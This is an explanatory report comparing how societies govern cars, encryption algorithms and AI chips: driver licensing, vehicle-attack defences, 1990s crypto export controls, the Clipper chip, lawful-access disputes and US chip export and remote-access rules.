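Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), in the Cochrane review *Graduated Driver Licensing for Reducing Motor Vehicle Crashes Among Young Drivers*, collected 34 studies, mostly from North America. In the first year of a scheme, crashes per head among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5%, and injury crashes by a median of 21%. These medians come from small groups of studies that adjusted for other trends, and the individual results for injury crashes ranged from 2% to 46%. Licensing laws were not assigned to states at random. Figures per head also count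 teenagers who drove less, or not at all, because of the rules, so the fall in crashes is a real safety benefit but doesn't mean that each teenager on the road drove better.

Graduated licensing may also delay some fatal crashes rather than prevent them. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, compared US states from 1986 to 2007. Programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. The researchers estimated that graduated licensing had been associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds. One possible explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied in most states, and then started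 driving with little practice.

Most studies suggest that lower alcohol limits reduce fatal crashes. Fell and Scherer (2017) pooled international studies and estimated that a limit of 0.05 grams per decilitre of blood or lower reduces fatal alcohol-related crashes by about 11%. Utah lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 at the end of 2018. An evaluation for NHTSA by Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that Utah's rate of fatal crashes per mile driven was 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, compared with a fall of 5.6% in the rest of the country. Utah is only one state and has unusually few drinkers, so other places might not see the same reduction.

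Scotland made the same change in December 2014, while England and Wales kept the old limit. Using England and Wales as a comparison group, Haghpanahan and colleagues (2019) found no reduction in Scottish road accidents. They suggested that the police had not enforced the new limit enough. That would fit the way the chokepoint works, since the road lets officers stop drunk drivers but doesn't ensure that they will.

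### Safer cars or safer driving

The long-run record appears to be a success for both technical safety and the governance of use, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. The usual measure is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. The figures below up to 2020 come from FHWA, and the 2025 estimate comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

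| Year | Deaths | Miles travelled (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1973 | 55,096 | 1,313 | 4.20 |
| 1974 | 46,049 | 1,281 | 3.60 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 3,262 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 2,904 | 1.34 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

The US traffic death rate per 100 million vehicle miles fell by 80% between 1966 and 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. But the rate had already fallen by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before the first federal vehicle standards took effect in 1968. *Highway safety 1979*, a US government report, attributed a 39% reduction since 1966 to the combined effect of federal vehicle standards and highway programmes. FHWA's figures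 show that 39% was the entire fall over that period, so this attribution leaves no share for better hospitals or for whatever had been lowering the rate in earlier decades.

To estimate how many lives vehicle safety features save, NHTSA starts with actual crashes and uses the measured effect of each feature, such as a belt or an airbag, to calculate how many more people would have died without it. Using this method, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimated in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* that these features saved 40,099 lives in 2019, with 27,723 attributed to the federal standards and 12,376 to features that manufacturers had adopted voluntarily.

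At the 1966 death rate, the miles that Americans drove in 2019 would have led to about 179,000 deaths. Adding the 40,099 lives saved by vehicle technology to the 36,355 actual deaths suggests that about 76,000 people would have died in 2019 with the old vehicles but with modern drivers, roads and hospitals. By this rough calculation, vehicle technology cut deaths by a little over half, from 76,000 to 36,000, and everything else together also cut them by a little over half, from 179,000 to 76,000. Traffic law is only one of those other factors, and the calculation doesn't show how much it contributed.

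The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks. If he was even partly right, some of the crashes in NHTSA's data would not have happened in older cars, and the agency's estimate of lives saved is too high.

Seat belts show why no calculation could fully divide the credit between vehicle technology and laws on its use, since a belt law achieves nothing in a car without belts. Federal rules required belts in new cars by 1968, but laws requiring people to wear them began only in 1984, with New York, as ABC 17 News recounts. Simons and colleagues credit vehicle technology with saving 4,869 lives in 1984 and 10,042 in 1987. Americans did not replace their cars nearly that fast, so most of the increase probably came from people fastening belts that were already there. Simons and colleagues agree that rising belt use added to the benefits over the whole period.

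Sudden changes in road deaths give a better view of the part driving plays, because the cars on the road change little from one year to the next. Deaths fell by about 9,000 between 1973 and 1974, when the oil crisis pushed up fuel prices and Congress set a national speed limit of 55 mph. Miles travelled fell by only 2.5%. In 2020, during the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles, but 7% more of them died on the roads. Neither year isolates the effect of the law, since fuel prices and empty roads also change how people drive, but both show that safe vehicles do not guarantee safe roads.

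### Vehicles as weapons

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a rented 19-tonne lorry into a crowd on the seafront in Nice and killed 86 people. The hire was an ordinary transaction. In the preceding days, city cameras had filmed him driving the lorry along the promenade, where the city barred lorries of that weight. An officer could have fined him, but he would have looked like a delivery driver taking a short cut.

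On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck down Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people before police shot him dead. He had rented the truck through Turo, an app on which owners rent out their own vehicles. Turo said he had a valid driving licence and had passed its background check. Until he turned into the street, he had done nothing a traffic officer would normally look for.

The police had parked a car across the entrance to Bourbon Street, but the attacker drove round it on the pavement. The city was replacing its old bollards at the time. Most responses to such attacks have been physical barriers. Nice put bollards along its promenade. In early 2018 New York announced $50 million for 1,500 bollards, after an attacker in a rented truck killed eight people on a cycle path. Organisers of markets and parades now plan where to put concrete blocks and parked lorries, and how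 to let ambulances through without leaving a gap for an attacker.

Hire firms can also control access to large vehicles, which are expensive and which most people don't own. Britain set up a voluntary scheme under which rental companies check identities, train staff to notice suspicious customers and work with the police. Obstacles to hiring can make a difference. One of the men who attacked London Bridge in June 2017 had tried to hire a 7.5-tonne lorry that morning, but his payment failed, and they used a smaller van instead. They still killed eight people, most of them with knives. Hire checks cannot stop a driver who steals a lorry, as the Berlin attacker did in December 2016, or who uses his own car, as in Charlottesville in 2017.

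Vehicle design has helped at least once, by accident. German media reported that the lorry in Berlin stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic brake, designed for inattentive drivers, had detected a collision. Drivers can often override such systems by pressing hard on the accelerator, so they are a poor defence against someone who knows this. NHTSA wants automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles for ordinary safety reasons. Potter reports that the agency estimated the standard would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully phased in. In November 2026 NHTSA delayed the deadline by two years.

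Plates and registration do not show whether a truck is carrying a bomb or furniture, so they are more useful after an attack than before one. In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh used a rented truck to carry the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. About 90 minutes later a state trooper stopped him on the motorway because his car had no number plate, and arrested him for carrying a gun. Investigators meanwhile traced the truck to a rental office from an identification number on its wreckage, and this evidence helped to convict him.

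Traffic law governs the expected use of a car well, but it barely addresses deliberate attacks, in which the driving looks normal until the last few seconds. Police intelligence, event planners and hire firms have to deal with these attacks, and do so imperfectly. Governments can tolerate this because the attacks are rare and a driver can only hit people within reach. In the United States, ordinary crashes killed about 100 people a day in 2025.

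## Encryption algorithms and export controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A cipher, or encryption algorithm, is the list of mathematical steps for scrambling the message. Anyone who knows the steps and has a computer can use the cipher. Drivers need public roads, where police officers can stop them, but people who encrypt messages don't depend on anything comparable.

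### Why an algorithm has no natural chokepoint

The owner of an algorithm has little control over it, as the history of the RC4 cipher shows. RSA Data Security, an American company, sold RC4 to software makers in the early 1990s and kept its steps secret. In September 1994 someone posted them anonymously to an internet mailing list. RC4 is so simple that a programmer can memorise it and write it out in a few dozen lines, so once the steps were public the company could no longer decide who used it. An AI company likewise cannot take back model weights once it has published them.

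Encryption algorithms can also be exported on paper. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to prosecute him for exporting munitions, then dropped the case in January 1996. In 1997 his supporters printed the source code of a newer version as a set of books, which American law allowed anyone to export. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

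Permitted uses are just as hard to tell from forbidden ones. A bank, a dissident and a drug dealer can all use the same cipher, and their encrypted messages all look like random characters to an outsider. A cipher that let an observer tell the dealer's messages from the dissident's would be a bad one, because it would leak information about their contents. Better encryption therefore makes inspection harder, whereas good brakes do not stop a police officer from measuring a car's speed.

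### Munitions rules and 40-bit keys

The US government tried to govern the use of encryption anyway. Until the 1970s it had little need to, because hardly anyone outside governments used encryption. Then computers created commercial uses for it, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secret key over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing intelligence. Vermeer recounts that the agency failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, and then warned a professional engineering society that one of its symposiums would violate arms export rules. After bad press and congressional hearings, the NSA began talking to universities in 1979, and they accepted a limited security review of their research. Vermeer regards this as an early success that depended on consent,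 and that consent faded as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption.

The main legal tool was the munitions list. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that Americans could make and sell any cipher at home, but needed an arms control licence from the State Department to export one or even to offer free encryption software for download. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product.

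From 1992 the government gave quick approval to mass-market software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The last column of this table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Where people used it | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
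| 40 bits | Export versions of software | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES, the US government's standard cipher from 1977 | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | US versions of web browsers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Even the slower computers of the 1990s could break export-grade encryption. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took about eight days to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using 120 workstations and two larger machines. Netscape had to maintain both a domestic and an export version. Both could run RC4 and differed mainly in how much of the key was secret, and many Americans ended up with the weaker version because it was easier to download. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, instead used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits in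 a form that the NSA could read, which left the agency 40 bits to guess.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, provided the government could read the messages. The system was called key escrow, and its first product was the Clipper chip. AT&T had been about to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a significant quantity of the devices.

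Blaze, who was then a researcher at AT&T, describes how the system worked:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret unit key. Two government agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was any use without the other.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key for that call only.
3. Each chip sent the other a short block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the session key that only the unit key could unlock, and a checksum, which is a short number for detecting errors or tampering. A second key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.
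4. The receiving chip tested the block and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
5. Police with a wiretap recorded both the call and the block. They opened the block with the common key and read the serial number.
6. They gave the serial number to the two agencies, combined the shares they received into the unit key, and used it to recover the session key and then the call.

The weakness was in step 4. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the copy of the session key was genuine. It could only check the 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try invented blocks until one passed. The call would then go through with the full strength of the government's cipher, and the police would find nothing useful in the block.

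Trying enough blocks took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average, which is a long wait before a phone call but tolerable before sending a file. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist whom the government had asked to evaluate the system, did not think the flaw undermined Clipper. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's computer standards, replied that the system had met its basic design aim and stressed that companies could choose whether to use it (NIST, 1994). But because the system was voluntary, criminals could encrypt their messages with something else and hardly needed Blaze's trick.

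Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum. The database of keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. The AT&T telephone device cost over $1,000, and no other company brought out a full product based on the system. According to GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, many countries had expressly rejected key escrow by then and France had abandoned its own system.

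### The count of foreign products

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the export rules as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that this spread would reduce their access in the long run. The study committee, led by former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls progressively without abolishing them, and allowing exports of DES immediately.

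In November 1996 President Clinton partly relaxed the controls by taking commercial encryption off the munitions list and giving control of it to the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that 56-bit encryption was weak by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

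The controls could work only if foreigners could not easily get strong encryption elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. The total was 149 higher than in December 1997, and they judged the average quality of foreign products to be comparable with that of American ones.

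They also described Brokat, a German company that had entered internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. An advisory committee to the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had half the European market. Export rules had helped create a competitor that the US government could not regulate.

The count has weaknesses. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. The researchers found most new products through web searches, and only 167 of the 805 clearly used ciphers stronger than DES. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. Still, a buyer who knew what to look for needed only one good foreign product, so even 167 suggests that a determined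 foreign customer did not need an American supplier.

### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the code as expression. They also held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication, because the rules set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no proper court review. The appeals court later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first.

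Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government could still regulate code for what it does if the government's interests were strong enough, and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

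Neither case ended with a final ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional, but both showed that controls on algorithms face a legal obstacle that controls on centrifuges do not, because programmers explain ciphers to one another by writing them down.

### What the controls achieved

In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People who published source code only had to tell the government where they had posted it. CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the 1999 count, "arguably" led to changes in the rules, according to George Washington University's description of it. The two lawsuits and pressure from software companies probably mattered at least as much.

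The controls still had some effect. Large software companies obeyed them because, unlike someone posting anonymously, they could not ignore the law. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or phone, so strong encryption reached ordinary users later than it might have. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited its spread around the world, although the motivated users who most worried the security agencies could still get it. The controls caused a delay, as intelligence officials had expected, but outsiders cannot tell how much useful intelligence it produced.

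The government had gained this time by changing the product. It could not withhold strong encryption from suspects alone, so it weakened the encryption of everyone who used the export versions, including Americans. Companies designed the web's basic security during the same years, and Blaze thinks the fight distracted the people who might have improved it.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Web servers and browsers start a secure connection by agreeing on which ciphers to use. During the 1990s, engineers added weak "export-grade" options to the list so that American products could connect to foreign ones. Many servers still accepted these options fifteen years after the export rules had changed.

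In March 2015 a team that included researchers from Microsoft and the French institute INRIA announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, could alter the opening messages of a connection so that the server offered an export-grade 512-bit key. (The keys in the table above are for a different kind of cipher, so their lengths are not comparable.) Several browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key, which the attacker could then break in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Scans found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted, including the server for the NSA's public website, would use such keys.

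Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described a similar attack called Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the connection protocol rather than a bug in some browsers. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a single calculation of about a week, the researchers could therefore break individual connections to those servers in around a minute.

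Browser makers fixed both problems quickly, and neither announcement followed a known crime. Vermeer links the same practice to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers had nominal 80-bit keys but an effective length of only 32 bits, or about four billion possibilities, which a laptop could search. Some police forces had the weak radios, although the government had weakened encryption partly to help the police and intelligence services.

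### Public tests of algorithms

Checking whether a cipher is secure became a separate job from deciding who may use it. To replace DES, NIST held an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break one another's. It chose a design by two Belgians in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard. The judges assessed how well the ciphers resisted attack and how fast they ran, which did not require knowing who would use them.

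This works only if the judges want the cipher to be strong. NIST had also approved a method of generating random numbers from the NSA, called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers warned in 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, and therefore the keys made from it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 added to the suspicion, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. NIST lost some of the trust that its standards depend on, because an agency that wanted access to messages had helped judge whether they were safe.

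### Wiretaps, phones and courts

Police and courts govern the use of encryption at other points, the first of which is the telephone company. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a US law of 1994, requires telephone companies to build networks that let police with a court order listen to calls. A company does not have to decrypt what its customers have encrypted unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

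Online services that hold their customers' keys can also answer warrants. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that Apple's iCloud, which stores copies of users' data, works this way by default. Apple keeps a set of keys to help customers who lose their phones, so it can also decrypt data for the police. With end-to-end encryption, only the people at each end of a conversation hold the keys, so the company cannot decrypt it.

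Police can get around encryption by going to the phone itself, where the message has to appear in readable form. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside firm opened the phone. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and collected messages from the handsets. Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests by June 2023. Courts try the accused for drug dealing or murder, whatever cipher they used. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a password is also a crime.

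Blaze thinks that encryption pushed police towards these targeted and more accountable methods. He cites the US government's wiretap report for 2010, in which officers encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 cases and were never prevented by it from recovering the evidence. These figures are weaker evidence today, because WhatsApp did not finish adding end-to-end encryption until 2016. They also exclude locked phones and any wiretaps that police did not request because they expected to hear nothing.

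### The argument over built-in access

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer security experts including Blaze, argues against requiring companies to build in access for the police. It makes three technical objections. First, modern messaging systems delete each key soon after using it so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages, but built-in access requires somebody to keep a way to read them. Second, adding access makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Third, whoever holds the access keys becomes a target for criminals and foreign spies. The paper also raises the question of which governments would get access, since a company that complies with a British order will find it hard to refuse one from China.

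The concern about targets has precedents in two intrusions that used or reached systems meant to help the police. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance.

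The police case for access to encrypted data starts from the courts' long-standing power to authorise searches of homes and telephone lines. In a 2014 speech James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that phone companies should not be able to put evidence beyond the reach of a judge's order. The European Commission has said that 85% of criminal investigations now depend on electronic evidence, according to Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade* (2025). Politis' *Europol* reports that in November 2026 Jürgen Ebner, Europol's acting head, told members of the European Parliament that criminal groups already use encrypted communications. He wants to strengthen the agency's decryption tools. But breaking into phones is expensive, and a method stops working when the manufacturer fixes the flaw it relies on. Breaking into phones also does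 little for a child whose abuser nobody yet suspects, because the police need a suspect before they know which phone to break into.

The disagreement is largely about whether companies can give the police access without giving it to others. Apple's default iCloud protection is evidence that a large company can hold customers' keys for years without a known disaster. But Apple chose that design for its own service and can change it. A legal mandate would cover many companies, some less competent. Criminals could avoid it by using software from a country or volunteer group that ignored the law, so access would be most useful against people who had made little effort to hide.

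### Britain's order to Apple

Apple also offers an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, under which only the user can decrypt most iCloud data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected this way. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Computer Weekly explains that such a notice obliges a company to be able to help when it receives a warrant, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve it.

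Apple withdrew the setting in Britain and brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Three of its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describe what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple started a second in July 2026. Singh writes in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that the new order applies only to users in Britain. The Home Office says that the law has strict safeguards and that it uses these powers only when necessary.

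The government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had given Apple a notice and had failed to show that confirming this would damage national security, as The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports. The judges will decide later how much of the notice the public may see. The ruling does not cancel the notice, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, British users cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, but iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

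The new notice is narrower than the old export rules because it applies to one company's service in one country. But Apple had already responded to the first, broader order by withdrawing a security feature from all its British customers, most of whom the police have no wish to investigate. Criminals in Britain can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them.

### Plans to scan messages in the European Union

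In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for giving police lawful access to data, with decryption as one of its six areas. The EU's longest dispute over such access concerns messages that contain images of child sexual abuse. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to search for such images and for attempts to groom children. Mondaq's *Chat Control* traces the negotiations since then. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted services, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, proposed dropping compulsory orders.

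A temporary rule had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily since 2021. In March 2026, Parliament rejected an extension by 307 votes to 306, and the rule lapsed on 3 April. In July, 311 members opposed reviving it and 228 supported it, but the Council brought it back. It now runs until 2028, as reported in Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

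The governments then returned to compulsory orders. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* reports that an internal paper of 27 November by the Council's Irish presidency proposed making the voluntary rule permanent and adding orders aimed at individual users or specific parts of a service. It was unclear whether these orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services. Doing so would require client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks each message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Such a phone would be close to what Doctorow described, a computer with extra software that works against its owner.

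Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?* reports that 629 scientists and security experts urged the EU in early December to reject such scanning. They wrote that people can evade the existing methods or manipulate them to incriminate others. According to F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle*, they also said that no system has an error rate below a few per cent for images not yet in any database. Even at an error rate of 1%, a service carrying a billion private pictures a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them. The signatories support Parliament's alternative, which limits scanning to people whom a judge has identified as suspects. Negotiators planned to conclude the talks on 8 December.

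## AI chips as a point of control

Training a large AI model requires a great deal of hardware, whereas a few lines of text are enough to spread a cipher. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it does well on example data. Developers of the largest models run thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. They measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and call the processing power "compute". Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. Its H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

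### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through chips. Some of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. The paper divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. It argues that four properties make chips easier to govern. Large clusters of them are detectable. They are excludable, meaning that a seller can withhold them from particular buyers. Their processing power is quantifiable. Few companies can make the best ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns.

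Fissile material has much the same properties, but the details differ.

| Property | AI chips | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A large cluster fills a building and draws megawatts of power | 8 kg of plutonium takes up less than half a litre, though the plants that make it are large |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, but its owner can rent it out over the internet | A bomb-maker has to have the material in hand |
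| Quantifiable | In operations per second, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling | In kilograms, and the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes |
| Few suppliers | A handful of firms make the best chips, then sell them by the million | About 25 plants make or process the material, and little of it is for sale |

The most important difference between AI chips and enriched uranium is that chips can be rented and used remotely. A customer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, whereas a bomb-maker needs physical possession of the uranium.

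AI chips are also widely used for ordinary work, such as recommending videos, forecasting the weather and answering customers' questions, so inspectors could not treat every missing chip as alarming in itself, as they can a missing canister of plutonium. Large groups of chips are also easier to detect than small ones because they use more power. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, but 750 draw only up to about half a megawatt, which a factory might use.

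Yearly improvements in chips strengthen the position of whoever controls the supply, at least for a while, because a company that cannot buy new chips soon has worse hardware than its rivals. Uranium-235, by contrast, remains usable for hundreds of millions of years.

Sastry and colleagues do not claim that governing compute is enough. They expect algorithmic progress to make it less effective, and point out that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. They also warn that governing compute could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing, and use chip controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs.

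### US export controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and some of the machines for making them, to China. The first version of the rule restricted only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but slower at exchanging data, and sold it legally in China.

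A year later the bureau closed this gap. It replaced the test for connections with one for performance density, roughly a chip's performance for its size, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. The change was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, wherever they took delivery.

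Chinese companies then turned to renting the American AI chips they could not buy. Data centres in Southeast Asia could rent them out, and according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The practice looked lawful because the bureau had advised that someone who rents out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer.

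In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, capped the number that many countries could have, and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months there was no clear replacement.

### Sales to China, smuggling and tracking

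In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling some less advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a seller's shipments to China to half the volume it sells in the United States. It also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips and the buyer to guard against unauthorised remote use.

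The US government has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though approved sales do not always lead to deliveries. If all of the chips were H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, and a hundred companies shared them equally, each company would have 8,800. At 40% of full speed, one company's chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven months.

Other chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody keeps accounts for chips as the IAEA does for plutonium.

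Prosecutions give some idea of smugglers' methods. In October 2025 a Texas businessman pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group put out dummy servers for auditors to count. The IAEA's glossary lists a similar method of concealment that uses dummy fuel assemblies.

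In other cases it is less clear whether anyone broke the law. American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, the government wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of restricted companies. Sending controlled chips on to China without a licence would have been illegal, but the bureau had seemed to allow companies to rent out the chips' computing power to Chinese customers from abroad. Investigators have to know where the chips are to tell the two apart.

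A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km of cable away. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for locating chips, and it has since introduced a tracking requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some chip sales, as it can with arms sales. Neither bill would show who was using a correctly located chip over the internet.

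### The rule on remote access

The US government restricted the renting of advanced chips on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order replaced the official term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. The bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

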